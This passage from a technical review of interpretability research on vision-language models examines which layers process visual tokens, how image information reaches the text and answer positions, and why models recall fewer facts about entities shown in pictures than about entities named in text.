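| Question word | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Last position | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.63, 0.38 | 0, 0, 0.63, 0.38 |

The text rows are the same in both interventions, so any extra damage from skipping layers must come from the missing processing at the image positions.

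A researcher can also block attention from only the question word to the image patches. The last position keeps its normal attention weights and can still receive information directly from the patches.

### Visual tokens can skip the first layers

Palacios and colleagues applied both interventions to six VLMs that place visual tokens in the text sequence. They averaged performance over six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each, and scaled it so that the intact model scores 1 and a model that cannot access the image in any layer scores 0. On the GQA benchmark, for example, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9% with the image and 39.1% without it, so a scaled score of 0.9 would correspond to 59.6%.

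They first skipped more and more layers, starting from the input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (OneVision-4B) and InternVL2-8B, skipping the first six layers left the average above 0.9. Performance fell to the level of a model without the image only when they skipped about half the backbone.

They then skipped five consecutive layers at a time. This did the most damage around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (relative depth 0.25), layer 16 of 36 in OneVision-4B (0.44) and layer 12 of 32 in InternVL2-8B (0.38). Skipping windows at the very beginning or end of the backbone had no effect.

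On text-only tasks, by contrast, the models' performance fell to near chance when just a few early layers were skipped. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, a step that image patches do not need. This fits the LatentLens finding that visual tokens at the input mostly resemble text representations from the middle layers.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the question and the last position still went through every layer in the image experiment. The text experiment had no image positions, so it skipped layers at the text positions that contain the question and produce the answer. A closer comparison would replace the image with a caption and skip layers only at the caption's positions.

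If skipping some layers does no harm, the model can do without them, but they may still do something in the intact model. Suppose layers 5 and 20 can each copy "dog" from the image positions to the question. Skipping either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests one window of layers at a time will conclude that neither matters. Skipping cumulatively from the input avoids part of this problem because it removes all the early layers together, but it can't rule out that a later layer takes over an early layer's usual work.

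The early layers may also have little effect on visual tokens. Fan and colleagues found that the connector produces vectors with very large norms, which the early layers hardly change. Copying such a vector past six of these layers therefore gives nearly the same result as processing it. Either way, the connector's output is already in a form that the backbone can use from about layer 6 onward.

### Processing and transfer in different layers

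The difference between the two interventions is most informative in OneVision-4B. Blocking attention from text to image between layers 6 and 12 did not affect performance, but skipping those layers at the image positions as well greatly reduced it. This is direct evidence that the backbone improves the visual tokens in those layers before the text uses them.

Part of the damage could occur because the layer after the skip receives vectors from several layers earlier, which never happened in training. But this mismatch does little harm when the skip covers only the first six layers, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

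In LLaVA-1.5-7B, skipping layers and blocking attention hurt performance in the same layers. Palacios and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the image and transfers information to the text at the same time. But once blocking attention has removed most of the performance, skipping layers can't reduce it much further. The LLaVA result therefore shows where the transfer takes place, but not whether processing at the image positions also matters in those layers.

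### Removing the object's patches

In earlier experiments on which visual tokens matter, Neo and colleagues replaced selected tokens at the backbone's input with an average token calculated from 50,000 ImageNet images. They used COCO photographs with a single object of the target kind, covering about 2–4% of the picture. To exclude objects the model could guess from the scene, they kept only photographs in which it stopped identifying the object when they covered the object with noise.

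The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 stopped identifying the object in three tests: describing the picture, saying whether the object was present, and answering an open question such as "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
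| Most important by gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The gradient method selects the tokens with the greatest estimated influence on a "yes" answer. Replacing the tokens in the object's region did more damage than replacing slightly more of the tokens selected by this method. The unusually long vectors come from background patches that, according to earlier research on image encoders, store information about the whole image. Removing these vectors had almost no effect, so LLaVA-1.5 does not depend on them to identify small objects.

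The figures for the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that they come from about 40 images, although the filtered dataset has 4,318. A sample that small is enough to separate 72% from 2%, but the gap between 72% and 49% is less certain. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave a similar ranking in the description test, with 83% for the object with adjacent patches, 61% for the gradient method and 9% for random tokens.

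These tests establish where in the picture the information is when it enters the backbone. They do not identify the layers that use it.

### Two routes to the answer

To find the layers where the model extracts object information, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object and its adjacent patches to the last position, on 100 open questions. Blocking it in layers 1–10 preserved 99–100% of the original performance, compared with 90% for layers 11–20 and 82% for layers 15–24. They conclude that the model extracts this information directly from the image positions in the middle to late layers.

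Yet blocking this route in every layer still left 67% of the performance, so most of the answers must have reached the last position another way, such as through the question positions. Neo and colleagues also tested an earlier proposal that the model first summarises the picture in the bottom row of patches. Blocking attention from that row to the other patches had no effect.

The route through the question is the subject of *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, in which Zhang and colleagues mainly studied LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose backbone has 40 layers. They took six types of question from GQA, with an average of 920 examples each, and used only examples that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked a route in a window of nine layers around it and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

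$$\text{change} = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{intact}}}{p_{\text{intact}}} \times 100\%$$

Blocking the question positions from reading the image lowered the probability in two groups of layers. Blocking in about layers 0–4 lowered it by an average of 60%. Blocking around layer 10 lowered it by an average of 21% on four types of question and by less on the other two, which involve comparisons or logic.

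Zhang and colleagues then divided the patches into those containing the objects the question was about and all the others. The other patches accounted for most of the drop in the lower layers, and the patches with the relevant objects for most of the drop around layer 10. This is the evidence for the two stages they describe, in which general information about the picture reaches the question positions before information about specific objects.

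Next, the combined information moves from the question to the last position. Blocking that route in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the direct route from the image to the last position had little effect, except for a slight drop on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" These questions do not offer a choice of answers. Neo and colleagues also used questions of this kind, which may be why they found more information moving directly from the image to the last position.

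The 60% drop in the lowest layers may be compatible with the finding that visual tokens can skip the first six layers, because the two results use different measures. If the probability of "wood" falls from 0.90 to 0.36 and no other word exceeds 0.30, the probability has dropped by 60% but the model still answers correctly. The position of the drop is also imprecise, because a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8. Model size may matter too, since Zhang and colleagues found less early transfer from the rest of the picture in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results on object-specific transfer are easier to reconcile, because layer 10 of 40 is at a relative depth of 0.25, the same as the most damaging window in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

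### When another path replaces the blocked one

A path can matter even if blocking it with attention knockout has little effect. If the information "dog" normally moves to the question positions in layer 9 but could also move there in layer 15, blocking layer 9 may only delay the transfer. Blocking only a few layers at a time is the most likely to miss such a path. This could explain why blocking attention across ten layers (15–24) caused some damage in Neo and colleagues' experiment, while Palacios and colleagues found that skipping the late layers five at a time was harmless.

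Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, examined what happens to the information when a path is blocked. They averaged the vectors at the image positions ($X_V$) and at the question positions ($X_L$) and divided what the two reveal about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is the information that both averages contain. $U_V$ is the information found only at the image positions, and $U_L$ is found only at the question positions. $S$ is available only from the two averages together, as when an answer depends on whether two numbers are equal.

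In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, $U_V$ peaked early and declined with depth. By the last layer, $U_L$ made up about 82% of the total and $S$ less than 2%. The question positions contain any information that attention has brought from the image, so the answer may still depend on the image when $U_L$ is large.

Blocking the question positions from attending to the image increased $U_V$, $S$ and the total. Wu and colleagues interpret this as visual information becoming trapped at the image positions while the model compensates through joint processing. The increase in $U_V$ follows almost directly from how it is defined, since information that is never copied to the question cannot be shared with it. The increase in $S$ is better evidence that the blocked model combines the two sources differently, though it doesn't identify the layers or attention heads responsible.

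### What arrives at the last position

Information that has left the image positions should appear at the last position soon afterwards. Palacios and colleagues tested this with images from seven classification datasets, using ten classes from each. The prompt listed the classes as lettered options and changed the letters from image to image, so "dog" might be A in one prompt and C in the next. At each layer, they found the 30 nearest neighbours of every last-position vector and calculated how many belonged to the same class:

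$$\chi^l = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\mathcal{N}_k^l(i) \cap \mathcal{C}(i)\right|$$

$\mathcal{N}_k^l(i)$ contains the $k = 30$ nearest neighbours of example $i$ at layer $l$, $\mathcal{C}(i)$ contains the other examples of its class, and $n$ is the number of examples. If the classes are equally common, random neighbours would give a value of about 0.1.

The measure peaked at about 0.9 in the middle layers, then fell below 0.4 as the vectors regrouped by answer letter. In a separate test on four question-answering benchmarks, the accuracy of a linear probe trained to predict the correct option levelled off at about that of the full model.

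| Model | Most damaging five-layer window | Strongest grouping by class | Linear probe levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | around 8 | 12 | 14 |
| InternVL2-8B (32 layers) | around 12 | 16 | 16 |
| OneVision-4B (36 layers) | around 16 | 20 | 20 |

In all three models, the grouping by class peaks about four layers after the middle of the most damaging window. This order would be expected if attention first moves visual information to the text and the answer then forms at the last position. The logit lens detects the answer in later layers than the linear probe does, so the remaining layers seem mainly to convert an answer that is already present into the right output word. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B the lower-case form of the answer first became probable in the middle layers, and the capitalised form replaced it later.

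If the model treats images and captions alike, they should also lead to similar vectors. Palacios and colleagues compared these vectors using information imbalance, which is lower when neighbours in one set better predict neighbours in the other, and can differ between the two directions. In OneVision-4B, from about layer 17 to layer 27, caption prompts predicted the neighbours of image prompts better than the other way round. Text therefore gives the backbone somewhat richer representations, even after tuning on images.

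The researchers also measured image positions in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They averaged the vectors for the last 30% of the patches, which can contain information from most of the picture, and compared the result with the average over a caption's positions. The table shows the information imbalance between image vectors and text vectors from late layers, averaged over both directions. Image vectors from every depth matched late-layer text vectors best.

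| Image positions in | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–5 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Layers 6–17 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Layers 18–32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Tuning improved the agreement in the early and middle layers, where the interventions show that the image matters. Agreement was strongest in the late layers both before and after tuning, although skipping those layers hardly affects the answers. The model therefore uses the visual representations most in layers before those where they align best with text.

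### Comparing runs with and without the image

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, removed the image altogether and recorded when the last position began to differ. For each question $x$, they calculated the cosine distance between the last-position vectors with and without the image, and averaged it over a set of questions $D$:

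$$D_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(1 - \cos\left(z_{\mathrm{vis}}^l(x),\, z_{\mathrm{blind}}^l(x)\right)\right)$$

They divided the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer. In the early layers, the average distance was about the same for both groups. From some layer onward, it was clearly larger for the questions whose answers changed. They call this layer the visual integration point and found one in every model they tested.

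| Model | Layers | Visual integration point | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 9 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna-7B) | 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (Qwen2-7B) | 28 | 15 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 |

The exact layers are uncertain because the researchers mostly picked them by eye from the curves. An automatic rule moved the point in Gemma-3-4B from layer 20 to 16, and the one in InternVL3-8B from 16 to 17 or 20, depending on the dataset. In a separate analysis of LLaVA-1.5 at several stages of instruction tuning, the point stayed around layer 12 instead of 9. Its stability suggests that instruction tuning does not determine where the image starts to affect the answer.

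Long and colleagues formed the groups by whether the final answer changed. The model computes that answer from the last position's final vector, so the groups must separate somewhere before the output. Only the depth at which they separate is informative.

An early difference can also be unrelated to the answer. The researchers paired questions that need no image with random photographs and compared them with ordinary visual questions. Before the integration point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the irrelevant photographs changed the vector at the last position more than the relevant ones did. Adding an image evidently shifts the vectors regardless of its content.

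Probes at the question positions could decode object classes from the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, but only from later layers of LLaVA-1.5. The visual integration point, however, comes earlier in LLaVA-1.5 than in the other two models. A model can thus have information about an object at the question positions long before that information affects the answer at the last position.

### Training only the middle layers

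Palacios and colleagues next tested whether tuning only the middle layers is enough to build a good VLM. They repeated LLaVA-1.5-7B's instruction tuning but changed only the connector and layers 6–16 of the backbone. For comparison, they trained a version that changed only the other 21 layers, the word embeddings and the output matrix. They did the same with layers 8–25 of OneVision-4B, where each version tuned 18 layers. Each score is a percentage of the score from tuning every layer.

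| Measure | LLaVA: layers 6–16 | LLaVA: other layers | OneVision: layers 8–25 | OneVision: other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 image benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Six text-only benchmarks | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |
| Training time | 86.1 | 92.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 |

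Tuning about a third of LLaVA's layers worked nearly as well as tuning all of them. Among windows of eight consecutive layers, those in the early-to-middle part of both models also worked best, so the advantage of this part does not come from the number of layers.

LLaVA's gap may have another cause. Tuning the outer layers reduced its score on CommonsenseQA, a text benchmark, from 60.5% to 41.9%, so damage to its general language ability could account for some of the loss on image benchmarks. OneVision-4B had no such damage, and its gap was only 2.4 points.

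Palacios and colleagues offer evidence that vision is involved as well. They measured how much each benchmark relies on the image:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{\text{score with image} - \text{score without image}}{\text{score with image}}$$

For InternVL2-8B, for example, this value is 0.23 on ScienceQA, which tests mostly scientific knowledge, and 0.87 on CountBench, which tests counting. Benchmarks with higher values, averaged over four VLMs, tended to benefit more from tuning the middle layers, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across 18 benchmarks in both models. General damage to language ability would not obviously produce this pattern.

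Even so, the best layers to train may not be the ones where the model forms visual concepts. Tuning the outer layers alone gave 93.7% and 98.0%, so much of the ability must come from the connector or from what the backbone had already learned. Testing a version with an entirely untuned backbone would show how much of it does.

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B allows a cleaner test of where the text needs access to the image. Like Flamingo, it uses cross-attention, so the backbone has no image positions to refine. Multimodal training also left the language model's own weights unchanged. Keeping only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 gave 103.5% of the full model's performance, while keeping only those outside that range gave 39.5%. The middle layers must therefore matter at least partly because that is where the text representations can use image information.

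### Steering different kinds of concept

The best layer for an intervention may also depend on the concept. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared entities, visual styles, emotions and abstract ideas. For each concept, they used 100 pairs of images with and without it and steered the model with the difference between the average last-position vectors:

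$$h^l \leftarrow h^l + \alpha\left(\bar{h}^l_{\mathrm{with}} - \bar{h}^l_{\mathrm{without}}\right)$$

The bars mark averages over the 100 images of each kind, and $h^l$ is the residual stream for a new image. The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in the main experiments. GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the new response. The table gives the highest success rate at any layer, averaged over six models, and the layers in Gemma 3 where steering brought the response closest in meaning to the concept.

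| Kind of concept | Example | Highest success rate | Best layers in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | cat | 59% | one group in the middle, one at the end |
| Visual style | cartoon | 26% | spread throughout |
| Emotion | disgust | 75% | middle |
| Abstract idea | justice | 25% | late |

The patterns were similar in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 but differed in the Qwen and LLaVA families. Deng and colleagues attribute this to architecture and training, which models in the same family largely share. The best layers for emotions or abstract ideas in Gemma 3 therefore may not be the best in other VLMs.

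They also conclude that entities are stored in a few layers and abstract ideas across many. They measure spread as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 if steering works equally well at every layer and close to 0 if the effect is concentrated in one. Based on success rates, the spread averaged 0.07 for entities and 0.43 for abstract ideas. Based on the increase in the concept word's output score, it was 0.93 for entities and 0.94 for abstract ideas, so the contrast between them depends on how the effect of steering is measured.

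The researchers also obtained the vectors differently for each kind of concept. They asked for a concise description to extract entities, the emotional atmosphere to extract emotions, and the deep meaning to extract abstract ideas. The image pairs for entities used photographs edited to remove the object, while those for abstract ideas contrasted opposites such as peace and war. These differences in prompts and pairs may explain some of the variation in which layers worked best.

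The layer where steering works best is not necessarily the layer where the concept forms. Near the end of the backbone, a vector at the last position mostly determines the next word. Adding a "cat" vector there can make the model write "cat" even if all its visual processing happened much earlier. This may explain why some entities respond best to steering around layer 33 of 34 in the smaller Gemma 3. Deng and colleagues found no clear difference in meaning, or in the extracted vectors, between these entities and those that responded best around layer 19.

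The effect of steering also depends on the token position. When Rajaram and colleagues steered object classes at the image positions of LLaVA-NeXT, the effect was strongest in the early layers and weakened with depth. A change at an image position has to reach the text positions before they stop attending to the image, whereas a change at the last position can affect the output up to the final layer.

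Steering strength also affects how success varies by layer. With $\alpha = 5$, steering often succeeded in intermediate layers but failed in the last ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the large vector disrupted the text there. A weaker vector might have appeared effective in those same layers.

Deng and colleagues also subtracted entity vectors to test whether the model needs them. The model mentioned the entities much less often, especially when the vectors were subtracted in deeper layers. Yet the output scores for the entities' names rose, by the equivalent of about 14 to 18 logits in the deeper layers. They attribute this to cross-attention layers that keep supplying visual evidence. The Qwen, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-OneVision models in the study have no such layers, since they process visual and text tokens in one sequence. Ordinary attention to the image positions could restore some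 of the missing information, but testing this would require blocking that attention during the subtraction.

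## Late recognition and the recall of facts

Text-only language models retrieve many facts in their early layers. If a VLM recognises the subject of a picture only in its middle layers, that may be too late for the early layers to retrieve facts about the subject. Several VLMs recall fewer facts about things in pictures than about things named in text, and in LLaVA-style models the early layers contribute little to recall when the subject is pictured. The evidence that late recognition causes this gap is weaker, because the gap is about as large for entities that the backbone can identify with little processing of the image.

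### Two steps in one pass

Venhoff and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Too Late to Recall* with a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and the question "In which country is the entity located?" The model has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Earlier research on text models found that when a prompt names an entity, the feed-forward networks in early layers add related facts to the vectors at the name's positions, and attention later carries the relevant fact to the last position. On this account, a LLaVA-style model recognises the glacier only after the image vectors have passed the early feed-forward networks, so those networks cannot add facts about it.

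The idea comes from research on text-only models. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, they could first decode the performer, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine" around layer 9 of 32 on average, and the answer, Yoko Ono, at the last position around layer 16.

They also collected prompts that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. To give the early layers a second chance, they introduced back-patching, which saves a vector from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer during a second run:

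$$h_i^{\,l_{\mathrm{target}}} \leftarrow h_i^{\,l_{\mathrm{source}}}, \qquad l_{\mathrm{target}} < l_{\mathrm{source}}$$

For 32–66% of these failures, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and some might succeed by chance.

### Fourteen VLMs and their text scores

Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write a pool of 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia without naming the subject of each image. Each VLM first had to name the subject, and the researchers discarded the question if the model failed. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 questions. The text-only backbone answered the same questions with the subject's name in place of the image. Models such as Gemma 3 have no separate backbone, so their text scores apparently come from the VLM itself.

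The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show results with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to reason in writing before it answers.

| VLM | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
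| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Without written reasoning, 11 of the 14 models do worse with the image. The four LLaVA models lose 11 to 18 points. Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and still loses 12 points, so size alone doesn't prevent the loss. The two-point loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is small enough to be sampling error.

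Discarding misidentified images removes the most obvious explanation for the gap, but each VLM therefore answered a different set of questions, so scores in different rows are not directly comparable. The naming test also used a separate prompt, so a model that can name the glacier when asked may not identify it when asked which country it is in.

### The early site missing in LLaVA

To find out which layers retrieve the facts, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching on five VLMs and their text counterparts, with 100 correctly answered questions for each. They added random noise to the input vectors of the tokens that represent the entity, which are the name's tokens in text prompts and the visual tokens in image prompts. They adjusted the noise so that it typically changed the answer without making the output meaningless.

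They then estimated how much each attention or feed-forward output contributed to the difference between the clean run and the noisy one. For the output $H_l(t)$ at layer $l$ and position $t$, the score is

$$a_l(t) = \left|\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial H_l^{\mathrm{noisy}}(t)} \cdot \left(H_l^{\mathrm{clean}}(t) - H_l^{\mathrm{noisy}}(t)\right)\right|$$

where $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two runs' predictions. Suppose the noisy output is (1, 0), the clean output is (3, 1) and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.1). The score is |−0.8 + 0.1| = 0.7, so restoring the clean output at that point should lower the divergence by about 0.7. One backward pass gives scores for the whole model, whereas ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each output. The price is that the estimate assumes a linear effect, which large amounts of noise can make inaccurate.

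In the text models, scores were high at two sites, the early layers at the name's positions and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. When the entity appeared in an image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had high scores at the same two sites, but LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE had them only at the later one.

The test used only questions the model answered correctly, so the LLaVA models evidently recall some facts without the early site. The result shows that they use a different route, but it doesn't show that this route causes their errors.

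Another possible cause of the missing site, besides late recognition, is the large norm of LLaVA-1.5's image vectors. An early feed-forward network could respond correctly to the glacier but add too little to such a vector to affect the answer.

### Inserting the text model's outputs

Venhoff and colleagues next tested whether the LLaVA models could answer correctly if they received what the early layers normally supply. For each model, they took 100 questions that the VLM got wrong and its original backbone got right. They saved the outputs of the backbone's early feed-forward networks at the positions of the entity's name and inserted them into the same layers of the VLM.

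An image prompt contains no name, so they had to choose where to insert the outputs. They scored every possible starting position and used the one with the highest score. The score came from a gradient method similar to attribution patching, and estimated how much inserting the outputs there would move the VLM towards the backbone's answer.

On average, this corrected 35% of the answers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching the VLM's own image vectors corrected 13%. With 300 questions in total, the difference between 35% and 16% is far larger than sampling error, but the one between 16% and 13% is not.

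The random baseline complicates the interpretation. Supplying the early layers' outputs at unrelated positions should do little if the only problem were that the glacier's representation had missed those layers. The backbone produced these outputs from the glacier's name, so they contain its identity and probably facts such as "Argentina". Later attention heads may be able to retrieve this information wherever it enters the sequence, much as if the researchers had added a hint to the prompt.

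Choosing the best position also favours the main method. The researchers chose positions to produce the backbone's answer, which is correct for every test question, and reported the best of several layer ranges. A stronger control would choose positions in the same way but insert outputs for a different entity. The experiment is good evidence that LLaVA models can use facts from the text model's early layers, but it doesn't show that they would retrieve those facts themselves if they recognised the entity sooner.

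Back-patching tests the late-recognition account more directly because it adds nothing from another model, but the choice of layers may have been unsuitable. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, the researchers copied layers 6–16 into layers 1–11, although their own entity probe became accurate only in the middle-to-late layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied layers 27–37 into layers 13–23, which are not early in a 40-layer model. The low figure of 13% is therefore weak evidence against the account.

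### Naming the entity in writing

Chain-of-thought prompting is another way around the problem. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", its early layers can process the name like any other text. The image prompt asked the model to describe the picture, identify the entity, summarise what it knew and then answer.

With written reasoning, Pixtral-12B's image score rose above its backbone's text score, and the gap between the two scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 16 points to 8. The gap for LLaVA-MORE stayed at 18 points because both scores rose equally. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

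Models without signs of late recognition also benefited from writing out their reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points on images and its backbone gained 5 on text, while Gemma-3-12B gained 6 points on images and 1 on text. Writing must therefore help with images in some other way too, perhaps because a description draws attention to useful details. The image prompt also asked for more reasoning (three to four sentences) than the text prompt (two to three). Checking how often the reasoning contained the right name would show whether naming caused the gains.

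### The same gap within a single model

An earlier study, *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), tested each VLM on questions that named an entity in text and questions that showed it in an image. Its dataset, PopVQA, covers celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. For each model, the comparison included only the entities that the model could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when the text named the entity and 27.6% when an image showed it. Qwen2-VL scored 47.6% and 43.3%.

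Cohen and colleagues proposed that identifying the entity takes up so many layers that too few remain for recalling facts. They noticed that a model asked to name the spouse of the person in a picture often named that person instead, as though it had completed only the identification step.

To find out when identification ends, researchers ran the model on two pictures and asked it to name the subject. In each test, they chose one layer and replaced all the first picture's image vectors there with those from the second. When they did this at any layer up to 14, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the subject of the second picture. Around layer 20, its answer changed to the subject of the first. In the two versions of LLaVA-MORE they tested, the change came around layer 17 with a SigLIP encoder and layer 24 with CLIP.

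These layers show when the answer stops depending on the image positions, which is only an upper limit on when the model recognises the entity. Replacing the vectors at layer 14 also changes the information available to every later layer, so the new information may override what is already at the text positions.

A second experiment tested whether the image vectors need all this processing. Cohen and colleagues copied them from an early layer into every layer up to layer 20, so the backbone could read but not change them. When they froze the vectors at the backbone's input, LLaVA-MORE still named almost 50% of the entities with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and caught up only when the vectors came from layer 13.

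This allowed a direct test of the late-recognition account. If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for entities that LLaVA-MORE can name from image vectors frozen before layer 5. The table compares these "early" entities with the rest.

| Encoder and entities | Image accuracy | Text accuracy | Gap in points | Gap as a share of text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, early | 26.0% | 44.2% | 18.2 | 41% |
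| CLIP, late | 19.2% | 34.7% | 15.4 | 44% |
| SigLIP, early | 23.4% | 41.7% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP, late | 16.8% | 33.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

For the early entities, the gap was slightly larger in points but slightly smaller as a share of text accuracy. Early identification may therefore help a little, but most of the gap remains. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be available early at the image positions but not reach the question positions in time. Their test fits this explanation, since the text positions can still read the frozen image vectors at any layer.

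### Copying later image vectors back

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B handle five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and factual recall, when presented as text or as images. For each version of a task, they identified a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance.

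The text and image circuits shared few components. Even so, the parts at the question positions and the last position worked almost as well when the researchers swapped them between the two circuits. The parts that processed the image or the corresponding text were not interchangeable. Image vectors also grew more similar to the matching text vectors with depth, but the similarity became high only after the information had moved to later positions.

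Back-patching makes these later, more text-like image vectors available in earlier layers. It raised accuracy on image tasks by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. It helped less with text prompts in most cases, so the improvement probably didn't come only from extra computation.

Factual recall was an exception.

| Model | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Gap in points | Gain from back-patching |
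|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 38.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 14.2 | 1.8 |

The gains close only 6% to 13% of the gap, even though the researchers chose the best combination of layers for each model. For Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, back-patching text prompts helped more than back-patching images in over half the settings. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better identification may require more processing at the question positions.

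Gemma-3-12B had a gap of 14.2 points in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, but none on the benchmark in *Too Late to Recall*. These results don't necessarily conflict. Nikankin and colleagues describe no step that removes images the model can't identify, so their gap can include failures of recognition. Their text and image questions also covered different numbers of entities.

### Training, transfer and changes to the backbone

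The benchmark compared the fine-tuned LLaVA models with their original backbones, so some of the gap could come from knowledge lost in tuning. That loss can't explain the whole gap, because Cohen and colleagues found a large one within one set of weights. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B also lost five points on the benchmark, although its language model's weights were unchanged.

Training data is harder to rule out. The much larger multimodal training of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL could have taught them to recognise entities earlier, but it could also have taught them facts directly from images, such as photographs of the glacier with captions that mention Argentina. The detailed comparison of five models can't separate these effects. Training one architecture on increasing amounts of data would show whether the gap shrinks as recognition moves earlier.

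Weak transfer to the question positions fits the results for early entities in LLaVA-MORE and the finding that back-patching did little to improve factual recall. It also fits the probing results for LLaVA-NeXT, where object classes could be decoded at the image positions from the start. But it doesn't explain why early feed-forward networks don't retrieve facts at the image positions themselves, where the entity's identity may already be available.

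A difference in format could explain this. In three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08 between the connector's outputs and the backbone's word embeddings. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens enter in a form closer to middle-layer text. If so, the first feed-forward networks may not respond to an image vector even when it identifies the glacier.

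### Evidence from 2026

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found that early feed-forward networks can retrieve facts at image positions, at least in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave VLMs a false statement, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or with a picture. They used only entities and facts that the model had learned. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer rather than the false one in 2% of cases when the building was named and 83% when it was shown in a picture.

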